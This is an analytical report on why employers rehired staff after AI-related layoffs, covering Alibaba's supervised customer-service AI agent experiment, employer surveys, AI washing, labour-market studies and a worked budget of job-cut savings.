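The best test of how much work remains for people is an experiment at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer service workers and about 681,000 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that dealt with customers directly, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. It considered only standardised problems suitable for the AI agent, which made up 5.8% of all chats.

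Even with these simpler problems, people took over 65% of the chats that the AI agent started. In 44% of its chats, a monitoring program detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities, and in 9% it detected a frustrated or distrustful customer. In another 12%, the worker stepped in without waiting for the program.

Wang and colleagues compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish. Chats that the AI agent finished alone were about 48% shorter. Chats that it passed on were longer, by about 21% for technical problems and about 50% for frustrated customers. The paper reports these figures as 65%, 19% and 41% because it measured time on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages.

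The handover may not have caused all of the extra time, because the chats that people had to take over were probably harder from the start. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but they could not tell which customers in the comparison group would have become angry with a chatbot.

A longer chat also does not necessarily mean more work for staff, since the AI agent handled the first part. After taking over, workers exchanged between five and six rounds of messages with the customer, compared with about seven in the average chat. Including the chats that needed no help, workers averaged about 3.5 rounds per chat, or half the overall average. If rounds are a fair measure of effort, the AI agent saved roughly half of the work on 5.8% of the chats, or about 3% of all the work. This estimate excludes the time workers spent supervising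 the agent.

Alibaba's system dates from 2024. A current one could probably resolve more chats and more kinds of problem, so the share that people have to take over may have fallen a great deal. But employers that cut jobs in 2024 or 2025 had to use the software of the time, so the experiment is useful evidence about why some of them needed people again.

### Checking the software's work

In Careerminds' survey, 54.6% of respondents said AI had needed more human oversight than they expected. Just over 20% said the tools had underperformed, according to HRD. The two complaints overlap, since a tool that never made mistakes would need little checking. But a company can be satisfied with a tool's average performance and still have to pay someone to find its errors.

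Robert Half also surveyed 1,005 Canadian workers. Those who used generative AI spent 33% of their time on a task checking the output for accuracy and refining it, according to Canadian HR Reporter. AI could still save them time overall. If a report used to take an hour and now takes 30 minutes, including ten minutes of checking, the work needs half as many staff. But a manager who left out the checking would keep only a third.

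Some of this extra work may be temporary. Robert Half uses the term "AI tax" for the time employers spend learning new tools, checking results and fitting AI into their processes before they see much benefit. An employer that dismisses staff when it buys the software has fewer people when it needs them most. McCann (2025) reports in *AI in Contact Centers* that a study at a utility company's call centre found AI can also add to the work of agents who keep their jobs.

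### Knowledge that left with the staff

About a third of Careerminds' respondents said their organisation had lost critical skills and expertise with the people it laid off, and 28.1% said the remaining staff lacked the skills to fill the gap. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility (2026)* describes two kinds of knowledge that a company can lose in this way: knowledge of how its systems developed and why they work as they do, and practical understanding that people acquire by doing the work and often never write down. The paper draws mainly on software development and extends its argument to other fields by analogy. It therefore explains how such losses could happen, but does not measure how common they are in fields such as customer service.

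Poor documentation also limits the software. Bussewitz reported that companies often lack good written procedures for tasks such as bookkeeping and data processing. If only one clerk knows that a certain supplier always invoices twice, neither the software nor a new clerk can learn it from the manual.

In August, an employer wrote in Fortune about laying off an employee and later rehiring him. The company had been moving from software consulting towards AI technology and needed new roles. The employer concluded that it was dangerous to pursue a new business model before finding out whether existing skills and institutional knowledge could be adapted to it. The employee's knowledge was still valuable, but the layoff came from a change in strategy, not simply from a chatbot taking over his work.

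If lost knowledge were the main reason for reversals, employers would try hardest to rehire the same people, because new hires would lack that knowledge. Visier's payroll records partly fit this explanation, since managers and long-serving employees were more likely than others to return. But those records cover layoffs of every kind, and companies may prefer experienced former staff whatever the reason for the layoff.

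AI can make up for some inexperience. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

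*Generative AI in Action (2026)*, which studied an earlier AI assistant at Alibaba, found a similar pattern. The weakest fifth of agents responded about 12% faster with the assistant, but the strongest fifth did not speed up, and on one measure their customers came back more often with the same problem. An employer that dismisses its best-paid agents and expects the assistant to raise the others to their level may therefore be disappointed.

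Even a real gain in productivity justifies only a limited cut in staff. If an AI assistant helps each agent solve 15% more problems per hour, 87 agents can do the work of 100. A company that dismissed 30 of its 100 agents would have to replace 17 of them to handle the same number of problems.

### Customers who wanted a person

Alibaba's customers rated the AI agent lower than human workers even when it solved their problems. On chats suitable for AI, workers who supervised the AI agent received ratings 0.41 points lower, on a five-point scale, than workers who handled such chats themselves. Chats that the AI agent finished alone scored 0.86 points lower than similar chats with people, although those customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI agent's communication style was the likely cause. Customers rated only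 17% of chats, so the scores may not represent all customers.

Bringing in a person did not always help. When the monitoring program passed a frustrated customer to a worker, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in comparable chats handled by people, and the share of customers who contacted Alibaba again was six percentage points higher. Workers also replied more slowly and wrote fewer messages in these chats than in others they took over. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, explained in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers make less effort because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. Chats passed on for technical problems were easier to rescue, with no measurable loss of quality. Employers that want people to save failing chats therefore need enough staff to step in early.

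Other research found similar limits. The Harvard Business School AI Institute described a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 conversations, in which AI suggested replies for the agents to use. According to Wang and colleagues, the suggestions made agents faster and customers happier in some chats, but worked poorly when the company had already let the customer down.

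The way a chatbot transfers customers can also annoy them. In a survey by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, customers strongly disliked transfers in which the next agent knew nothing about their problem. They preferred a personal handover even if they had to wait longer. Most chatbots cannot provide one, so agents spend time asking questions that customers have already answered.

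Dada and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a company that chooses how many human agents to employ and how much to spend on training a chatbot. In some examples, the company profited most by adding the chatbot without reducing staff and letting agents work longer on each problem before transferring the customer. In others, with different wages and training costs, it did best with only a chatbot or only people. Keeping agents can therefore make sense even when the chatbot works well.

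Alibaba's experiment offers some support for this. Workers who supervised the AI agent received slightly higher ratings (by 0.09 points) on the chats they still handled entirely themselves. They also switched away from those chats less often, apparently because they had more attention to spare. An employer that cuts jobs in proportion to the work its software takes over may lose this benefit.

Companies that sell AI report better results. In Salesforce's *State of Service*, a survey of 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026, 70% of organisations with AI agents said they saw measurable value within 60 days. Faster replies would count as value even if a company still needed all its staff, so many employers could report value and still reverse their layoffs. Elsewhere, Salesforce acknowledges that as AI takes over routine work, support staff are left with the hardest cases, including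 angry customers.

### Cuts made before studying the work

Many of these problems were foreseeable. According to Orgvue, 23% of companies that made layoffs based them on general assumptions about AI, without analysing the specific roles. In Careerminds' survey, 53.8% of respondents said a clearer understanding of what AI can do would have led to better decisions, and 55.1% said their company had not formally considered retraining people or moving them to other jobs.

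Poor preparation may not explain every reversal. Orgvue's rehiring rate was 32%, higher than the 23% of companies that admitted relying on general assumptions. If both percentages cover the same companies, at least 9% of them rehired without admitting this. Some may have studied the work and still misjudged it, and others may have relied on assumptions but been reluctant to say so.

Competition probably made employers less likely to study AI carefully. In Orgvue's 2026 survey of senior leaders, 57% said their organisation had deployed AI because competitors had, and 32% said they still did not understand how to make it work for the business. Andrea Derler, the Visier researcher, told Axios that many very senior executives had not had time to look into what AI could do, what it would cost and which jobs it could not replace.

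### Weak AI or poor planning?

Gartner's analysts have blamed both immature technology and employers' planning mistakes. Those who cover customer service mainly blame the technology. But in March one of them, Kathy Ross, also told employers that most of them were "understating the talent required to make AI successful".

Gartner's human resources analysts pointed first to poor planning. Caitlyn McDonough said in October that many organisations were making decisions about AI and staff "in the wrong order", choosing how many people to dismiss before they knew what the work required. She and her colleagues' argument was supported by Gartner's July 2026 survey of 297 human resources chiefs, in which 19% of organisations had effective planning, defined as planning that helped leaders understand how work was changing, account for AI and adjust staffing to match business goals.

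Gartner reported that these organisations were 1.4 times more likely to exceed their revenue goals and 1.5 times more likely to exceed their cost goals. This does not establish that planning caused the better results, since successful companies may have more resources for careful planning. It also does not show that planning prevents reversals, because Gartner published no comparison of how often the 19% and the other 81% rehired people.

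Orgvue makes the strongest claim, writing that high-profile failures "have not been caused by technology" but by poor or absent workforce design. This overstates the case, because even a badly planned cut might have worked if the software had been able to do everything the dismissed employees did.

Companies needed people because the software had limits, but poor planning had already led them to dismiss those people. In the example of 1,000 requests, a company that knew how long the difficult ones would take would have kept 30 agents from the start and had nothing to reverse. Alibaba's software needed help with most of its chats, but its use did not depend on dismissing people first. Before extending the system to all workers, the company identified suitable problems, made a worker responsible for every chat and ran a trial.

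If weak software is the main cause of the reversals, they should become rarer as AI improves. But they could continue if the main cause is poor planning, because employers may respond to better software with larger cuts that again exceed what the software can do.

### Growth in demand

Growth in demand can lead an employer to rehire even if its software works well and it planned correctly. Suppose the company in the example keeps the right number of agents, 30, and its software still settles 90% of requests. If customers then send 1,300 requests a day instead of 1,000, people must handle 130 of them, which takes 39 agents. The company hires nine people for work like that of the agents it dismissed, and a survey would count it among the employers that reversed an AI job cut.

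Growth of this kind is plausible in customer service. Most leaders in Gartner (2026)'s survey said they were supporting more customers with a steady number of staff. A company could distinguish growth from failing software by dividing staff hours by the number of requests. The result should stay about the same if only demand has grown, but rise if people are taking over work the software was supposed to do.

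Robert Half published no such figures. It also did not report how many of the 38% of Canadian managers who cited rising demand gave no other reason, so growth alone could account for anywhere from none to 38% of the reversals in that survey.

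## Were the jobs cut because of AI in the first place?

Few of the jobs were cut because AI had already taken over the work. Gartner attributed only about 1% of layoffs in 2025 to productivity gains from AI. Employers also cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later or wanted to spend the money on AI. Some probably cited AI to make ordinary cuts look better.

What later hiring shows about AI depends on why the employer cut the jobs. An employer that blamed AI for cuts it made because of falling sales may hire again when sales recover, and a survey would count this as a reversal even though it had nothing to do with AI.

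### Four reasons behind the cuts

Sometimes software is already doing the work when the employer cuts the job. IBM's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that the company had let 200 human resources employees go and replaced them with chatbots, according to OODA Loop's *In recent layoffs, AI’s role may be bigger*. That statement is better evidence of the cut than the articles about IBM's supposed reversal gave, but it does not show that IBM restored any of the 200 jobs.

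Other employers cut jobs because they expect AI to take over the work. Commonwealth Bank fits mainly in this group, because it had installed its voice bot but misjudged how many calls staff would still have to answer. Such expectations are often too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% of respondents in 2026 said it had. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected a reduction in the following year.

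An employer may also cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do those jobs. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Another software company, Autodesk, cut 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales, while redirecting investment towards AI.

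Finally, an employer may blame AI for layoffs it made because of weak sales or earlier over-hiring, which is called AI washing. Gartner's *A CCO’s Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for overstating how much AI has improved efficiency. By that definition, a company is also AI washing if it cuts jobs to fund AI but claims that AI has made the staff unnecessary.

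Several of these reasons can apply to the same cut, and outsiders often cannot separate them. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 workers in February 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said a much smaller team using its AI tools could "do more and do it better". He may have meant work the tools had already taken over or work he hoped they would take over. As a rough test, Human Resources Director suggests asking whether the employer can name the work that AI will change. If it can't, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

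### Gartner's count for 2025

Gartner studied nearly 1.4 million jobs and found that 21% of layoffs in the first half of 2025, and 13% in the second, were related to AI in any way, according to CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about ‘repositioning’ than ‘replacement’*.

| Link to AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer cut older parts of the business to spend more on AI | 17% | 7% |
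| Employer paused hiring in the hope of productivity gains | About 4% | 0.3% |
| AI had made staff more productive | Less than 1% | Not given separately (1% for all of 2025) |
| Any link | 21% | 13% |

The first-half figures roughly add up to the total, but the second-half figures fall between four and five points short. At least one of the figures may be wrong, or Gartner may have used another category. The count also includes hiring pauses, which are not layoffs.

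In both halves of the year, spending on AI accounted for far more layoffs than AI taking over work did. According to CFO Brew, two companies made most of the productivity-related layoffs in the second half. If Gartner misjudged either company's reasons, its estimate could change a great deal.

Gartner has also described these results confusingly. Its *Forget Layoffs* reports that 79% of "AI layoffs" had nothing to do with AI, then attributes them to companies moving staff and money into AI products. But in the count for the first half of 2025, the 79% are layoffs with no link to AI, and the moves into AI products are part of the other 21%.

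Employers attributed 4.5% of the US job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, according to Challenger. That is well below Gartner's figures for cuts with any link to AI, but more than four times its 1% figure for cuts due to productivity gains. Employers therefore seem to have named AI too rarely if cuts to fund it count, but too often if the only cuts that count are those where software had taken over the work. If Gartner's 1% also held for Challenger's total of 1.2 million cuts, software had taken over the work in about 12,000 of them. Even if employers named AI in all 12,000, those would be only 22% of the cuts attributed to AI. This is a rough estimate, since the two firms may have covered different employers.

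The share is probably higher in 2026, because AI has improved quickly and more employers report using it to cut jobs. But Gartner's count ends in 2025, before most of the AI job cuts that Challenger has recorded.

### Did employers use AI as cover?

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing where people are blaming AI for layoffs" they would have made anyway. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Altman also saw "some real displacement by AI" and did not know the exact percentage. Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios that AI can be a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". Both comments are opinions, and neither person estimated how common the practice was.

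Gartner's customer service analysts link most recent cuts to economic conditions. One of them, Emily Potosky, told CX Dive that most layoffs in 2025 had nothing to do with adopting AI, and blamed federal cuts and companies that had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. This is probably true, but most of those employers never claimed that AI was the reason, so it is not evidence of AI washing, although journalists often quote the analysts as further evidence of it. In Challenger's count, employers gave another reason or none for more than 95% of the cuts announced in 2025.

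The evidence in Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) has a similar weakness. Orgvue analysed the legally required annual reports (10-Ks) of 475 companies on Fortune's June 2026 list. It found that about 247 of them (52%) had reported restructuring, with severance costs totalling $49.4 billion. Fewer than 10% of those companies mentioned AI or automation in their filings. Orgvue linked 73% of the restructurings to ordinary operational changes, such as cutting costs and simplifying the organisation.

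A company has good reason to be more careful in a 10-K than in a press release, because it can face legal action over false statements to investors. An Orgvue executive argued that the filings "expose that narrative" of AI-driven layoffs. Showing this would require finding companies that blamed AI in public but gave another reason in their filings, and Orgvue's press release reports no such comparison. Employers attributed so few cuts to AI in 2025 that few filings would probably mention it even if every employer had been honest. The filings mostly describe 2025, before AI became the most common reason employers gave for announced cuts.

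"Cost reduction" does not rule out AI either. A bank that replaces 100 clerks with software reduces its costs, and it could truthfully give cost reduction as the reason in its filing without mentioning the software.

A poll by the job-search site Resume.org asked companies more directly whether they had blamed AI for layoffs when financial constraints were the real reason. According to People Managing People, 17% said they had, and another 42% said they "somewhat" had. The second figure is hard to interpret because a manager who cut jobs partly to save money and partly because of AI could choose "somewhat" without having misled anyone.

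Since March 2025, New York State's form for giving notice of large layoffs has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. If the share had matched Challenger's national figure for 2025, 4.5%, about seven would have done so. Some employers may therefore describe their layoffs differently to investors and to the state. They could be overstating AI's role to investors, but they could equally be understating it to the state to avoid attention.

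AI-related announcements have not reliably raised share prices, although pleasing investors is the usual explanation for AI washing. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford researcher on AI and work, told the Financial Times that many companies had announced cuts to "impress" investors, and Block's shares rose sharply after its announcement. But the Financial Times's analysis, reprinted in The Irish Times, found that fewer than half of AI-related announcements in the past year led to a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) described a study of US public companies that found an average share price reaction close to zero.

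Executives could still have had a motive to cite AI despite these results, because they choose their explanation before they know how investors will react, and several had seen Block's shares jump. Many of the companies also sell software, and their shares had already fallen sharply because investors feared competition from AI. The relevant comparison is with how their shares would have done if the companies had blamed weak sales.

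### Did employers hide AI's role?

Employers also have reasons to avoid naming AI as the reason for layoffs. One, according to Andy Challenger, is that doing so brings weeks of unwelcome headlines. Another is that companies need their remaining staff to use the software. Mark Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became much more negative after a company announced AI layoffs.

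There is some evidence that AI leads to more job cuts than employers announce. In a survey of finance chiefs by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, 44% planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers put the total at about 502,000, or 0.4% of all jobs. Employers had announced 142,393 AI-attributed cuts by the end of November, less than a third as many. Some finance chiefs may have dropped their plans, and others may have cut jobs without announcing it or left posts empty when people quit.

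Gartner also found that 20% of customer service leaders had reduced agent numbers because of AI, which suggests that the technology has had a real effect. These leaders run the departments concerned and had less reason to impress investors in a survey than in an announcement. The finding is compatible with Gartner's estimate that AI productivity caused 1% of layoffs, because customer service is unusually easy to automate and leaders can reduce staff without layoffs. The 20% could also include leaders who cut agents to fund AI. Potosky told CX Dive that this had happened especially in contact centres, and that AI-related layoffs were "not the result of AI successes".

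The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) was designed more carefully than most surveys to avoid prompting employers to blame AI. It first asked companies about hiring and layoffs, then offered AI as one of several reasons, and only afterwards asked about AI directly. In June 2026, about 7% of high-tech companies named AI as a reason for broad layoffs, up from 5% in December 2025, while 28% named efficiency. Companies could choose more than one reason, and some that chose only efficiency may have achieved it with AI.

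AI influenced planned layoffs more than completed ones. Among companies planning layoffs, the share that said AI had influenced their plans rose from 29% to 50% in the same six months. No company described the influence as significant in December, but 17% did by June. McKinsey's survey suggests that plans based on AI may prove too optimistic.

American evidence also points to a small but growing effect. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reported that 4% of service companies using AI in and around New York City had laid off workers because of it in the six months to August 2026, up from 1% a year earlier. These figures understate the relative increase because AI use also grew, from 40% of service companies in 2025 to 61% in 2026. The share of all service companies with AI layoffs therefore rose from about 0.4% to 2.4%.

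About 15% of the employers using AI said they had hired fewer people than they would have without it, nearly four times the share that had laid people off because of it. Another 13% said they had hired more people because of AI. Challenger's count can easily miss the reduced hiring, because an employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled has no layoff to announce.

Only 1% of laid-off workers surveyed by Gallup named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs, though Gallup cautioned that this figure may not capture AI's influence on restructuring and cost cutting. A salesperson laid off because their employer needed money for AI might know only that the company had reorganised its sales department.

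### Interest rates and over-hiring

Economists have tried to separate AI from other causes without relying on what employers say. They compare jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming, to jobs in which it can do few. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three Stanford researchers, found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other jobs since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

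Iscenko and Millet, two economists at Google, dispute that AI was the cause. According to Brookings' summary of their 2026 paper, job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the timing fits the rise in interest rates better. Google sells AI and would benefit from a finding that AI has not taken jobs from young people, but anyone can check the dates independently.

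*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the risk of unemployment. Its statistical model, which included interest rates, explained about 40% of the variation. Adding a separate AI effect after ChatGPT's release raised that share by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the paper acknowledges that the model can hardly separate the effects of AI and interest rates, because rates rose in the same year ChatGPT appeared. The result does more to weaken the claim that AI was responsible than to support the claim that interest rates were.

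The Stanford researchers replied that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They also compared workers at the same company at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that affects everyone at a company equally. On this stricter test, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They acknowledged that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier decline.

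*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) used the mix of junior and senior job postings to test the interest rate explanation. If higher rates reduce all hiring in finance by 20%, the number of postings falls, but the proportions of junior and senior jobs stay the same. The paper found that conditions in each sector explained only part of the change in the mix. AI could explain some of the rest, but so could other causes, since companies short of money may stop hiring junior staff first.

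Past over-hiring is harder to separate from AI because it affected many of the same jobs. A software company that hired too many programmers in 2021 and dismissed them in 2025 cut jobs that AI can partly do, whether or not AI was the reason. The US tariffs of 2025 came too late to explain a decline that began in 2022, but they may have contributed to later layoffs. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, told Fortune that companies were using AI to explain poor results that came from cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions.

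If AI had taken over a large amount of work, output per worker should have grown faster. In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics reported no such acceleration. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the Stanford researchers, calculated that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and saw this as an early effect of AI. One good year is weak evidence, and productivity can also rise when companies dismiss their least productive staff.

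Together, these studies suggest that AI has probably reduced hiring in some exposed jobs since 2024 but did not start the decline. They do not show which layoffs employers blamed on AI were really due to it.

### What the cause means for a reversal

Later hiring is evidence about AI's abilities only if the employer cut the jobs because AI was doing the work or because the employer expected it to.

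| Why the employer cut the job | What hiring for the same work would suggest |
|---|---|
| Software had already taken over the work | The software's faults became clear over time, or demand grew |
| The employer expected software to take over the work | The employer overestimated the software or underestimated the work left for people, or demand grew |
| The employer wanted money for AI | The work still needed people, or the employer could afford them again |
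| AI was cover for an ordinary cut | Business recovered, or the employer had cut too many jobs |

Employers that cut jobs to pay for AI may be especially likely to hire again, because nothing has taken over the work. Suppose a company dismisses 40 agents to pay for a chatbot that will take two years to build. Customers keep calling, so the company soon has to hire 20 agents. That company would count towards Gartner's forecast that half of companies will rehire, even though no customer had used the chatbot yet.

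This greatly limits what surveys of employers can show about AI. Suppose 100 employers said they cut jobs because of AI, and 32 later refilled some of those jobs. If only 25 of the 100 made the cuts because software had taken over the work or because they expected it to, at most 25 of the 32 reversals could be evidence about AI. If employers were equally likely to rehire whatever their original reason, only eight of the reversals would be.

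Orgvue's rehiring rate is the most useful survey result for this question because it covers only organisations that cut jobs on the promise of savings from AI. Robert Half's rate could include all four kinds of cut.

The cause of a layoff matters just as much when the employer doesn't rehire. If Autodesk never replaces the sales staff it dismissed, that will not show that AI can sell software. The company may have decided to spend less on sales.

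## Do AI job cuts save money once rehiring is counted?

AI job cuts can save money even if the employer later refills some of the jobs. In the example below, a company that cuts 100 jobs has still saved money after a year unless it refills about 60 of them. It is unclear how often real employers save money, because the surveys that journalists cite as proof that the cuts don't save money mostly didn't measure savings.

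### A budget for 100 job cuts

If a company cuts 100 jobs paying $60,000 each, it saves $6 million a year in wages. If it spends $1.5 million a year on AI and people to supervise it, and pays $1.5 million in severance (three months' wages per person), its net saving in the first year is $3 million.

After six months, the company finds it still needs people for some of the work and refills those jobs at $72,000 a year, 20% more than before. Hiring each person costs another 20% of the new salary. Each refilled job costs $36,000 in wages for the rest of the year and $14,400 in hiring, or $50,400 in total. Refilling 30 jobs costs about $1.5 million, which is half of the saving, and refilling about 60 uses up all of it.

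In the second year the company pays no severance or hiring costs, but it pays the new staff for all 12 months. It saves $4.5 million after paying for AI and supervision, minus $72,000 for each job it refills. The break-even point rises only slightly, to about 62 refilled jobs.

| Jobs refilled out of 100 | Saving in the first year | Saving in the second year | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
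| 0 | $3.0 million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 30 | $1.5 million | $2.3 million | $3.8 million |
| 60 | About zero | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 100 | Loss of $2.0 million | Loss of $2.7 million | Loss of $4.7 million |

A company can save money overall and still lose money on the jobs it should have kept. If this company had cut only 70 jobs from the start, it would have saved $1.65 million in the first year and $2.7 million in the second. Cutting 30 jobs too many cost it about $160,000 in the first year and $360,000 in the second. The first-year loss is smaller because the company saved six months of pay on those 30 jobs.

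The budget doesn't account for what happened to customers in those six months. If the company refilled 30 jobs, losing customers who bring in $1.5 million of profit a year would wipe out the first year's saving. A few expensive software errors could do the same. The budget also leaves out staff benefits. Including them would increase both the saving from each job cut and the cost of each job refilled.

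Ma argued that AI layoffs also undermine productivity by turning staff against AI, since companies whose employees wrote more favourably about AI tended to be more productive. But poor company performance could also cause the negative views, since employees of a struggling company may be gloomy about everything, including AI.

Axios reported that layoffs in general cost companies $1.27 for every $1 they save, including costs that are often overlooked. That is much worse than in the example, where the company that refills 30 jobs spends about 75 cents per dollar of wages saved in the first year. To reach $1.27, it would have to refill about 92 of the 100 jobs or lose a similar amount in other ways. The ratio also depends on the period it covers, because a company pays severance once but saves the wages every year.

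In a June interview with its analyst Jan Bansch, Gartner (2026) forecast that employers will rehire "up to 30%" of the employees AI replaced by 2029. The example's 30 refilled jobs out of 100 are therefore the most Gartner expected, and according to the table, a company that refilled that many would still save money.

### What employers said about the cost

Careerminds asked human resources professionals whether restoring roles had cost more than cutting them had saved. About 31% said it had, 42% said their organisation had broken even, and 27% said their organisation had saved money overall.

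In its heading for these answers, Careerminds said that 75% of organisations found the cuts "cost more than they saved". Only 31% gave that answer, and the 75% is a rounded total that also includes the organisations that broke even. In July, CPA Practice Advisor repeated the 75% in its own heading, although its text gave the three answers correctly.

The precise percentages fit 472 answers, split into 146, 200 and 126. Nearly the same number of respondents had reported layoffs due to technology such as AI, so Careerminds probably asked nearly all of them the question, although the percentages would also fit a group half that size.

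Companies in the survey reported much worse results than the example budget would suggest. In that budget, a company that refilled half of the 100 jobs it cut would still save almost $500,000 in the first year. Only 36% of the surveyed companies had refilled more than half, yet 73% said they had broken even or lost money. Their costs may have been higher than those in the example, or their savings lower.

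Many respondents may also have been guessing. A human resources manager is likely to know what recruitment cost, but may not have seen the bill for the software. The company in the example breaks even only if it refills close to 60 jobs, so it would be surprising if 42% of real companies had come close to breaking even. Someone who didn't know the answer could easily have chosen "broke even". The survey is reasonable evidence that some employers lost money by reversing their cuts, but 31% is a rough estimate of the share that did.

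### Gartner's study of returns on AI

In May, Gartner published a survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, conducted in the third quarter of 2025. All of the companies were testing or using AI agents or other automation, and about 80% reported workforce reductions. Companies with higher returns on the technology were about as likely to report reductions as those with modest or negative returns.

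Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that staff cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return". Gartner asked about returns on automation, not whether the layoffs saved more than they cost. Budget room is itself a saving, and the company in the example has $3 million more to spend after its first year if it refills no jobs, even if its executives are disappointed with the software.

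Companies also cut jobs for opposite reasons, which can hide any benefit from the cuts. One company cuts clerks because its software works well, while another cuts them because sales are falling. If the cuts improve the second company's return from a 10% loss to zero, it is still in the low-return group. The high-return and low-return groups could then report the same rate of cuts even though the cuts had helped both companies. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reported that many of the companies had reduced staff regardless of AI adoption, so the 80% is not a rate of AI job cuts.

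Most of the cuts were probably too small to affect returns much. According to *AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense* (2026), an article from the technology magazine CIO, the average reduction was between 1% and 15%. Poitevin told Angelo that the layoffs looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Comparing companies that cut jobs with companies that didn't treats 1% and 15% reductions alike, so comparing returns by the size of the cut would be more informative.

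The survey could also have missed a moderate effect of job cuts on returns, in either direction, because the sample was small. If 80% of the 350 companies had cut staff, only about 70 had not. Even in a random sample, chance alone could make the share of companies with high returns differ by about 13 percentage points between the two groups.

The study is better evidence against the idea that layoffs show AI is working. Poitevin told CIO that one would expect the companies with the best returns to be able to cut the most, but they didn't. Gartner found that these companies instead invested more in training and new roles, and advises others to do the same. But that advice relies on the same kind of comparison, and companies whose AI projects are going well can more easily afford training.

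### Have executives seen no gain in productivity?

Ma wrote that about 90% of executives in an Atlanta Federal Reserve study believed AI had not yet boosted productivity at their companies. The source is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed ran the American part. Across the four countries, 89% of executives, and 91% of those in the United States, reported that AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years.

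These percentages include the 31% of companies that don't use AI. If none of those reported an effect, the 11% that did were about 16% of the companies using AI. The average gain across all companies was only 0.29% over three years, but AI was far less capable for most of that period than it is now.

The study can't show whether AI job cuts save money, because more than 90% of the companies reported that AI had not changed their number of employees. Sales per employee is also a poor measure of savings. A company that cuts ten of its 100 employees and keeps the same sales raises its sales per employee by 11%, even if the software costs more than the ten people did.

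A second survey involving the Atlanta Fed found larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other senior financial executives at about the same time. On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. The median estimate for 2025 was zero, so at least half reported no gain that year.

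The researchers also calculated the gain indirectly, by taking the change in revenue that each executive attributed to AI and subtracting the change in employment. If AI raised revenue by 2% and reduced staff by 1%, for example, the gain would be about 3%. This method gave an average of only 0.6% for 2025. Baslandze and colleagues think better work takes time to bring in revenue, which would explain the gap. The executives may also have overestimated how much AI helped.

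Few of these companies seem to have bought AI mainly to cut staff. On a scale from 0 to 4, executives rated the importance of reducing labour costs at 2.0 on average, compared with 2.9 for making production more efficient. Gains in revenue per worker were most closely linked to better products and reaching more customers. Employers can therefore profit from AI without cutting jobs, but this doesn't mean those who cut jobs lost money.

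Employers can also reduce staff without paying severance, by not replacing people who leave. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, British companies that expected AI to shrink their workforce predicted that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. In the example, avoiding severance would raise the first-year saving from $3 million to $4.5 million once all 100 posts were empty. Emptying them would take longer, because the company would have to wait for people to leave, but it would have time to find out how much work the software could do.

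### The rising cost of AI

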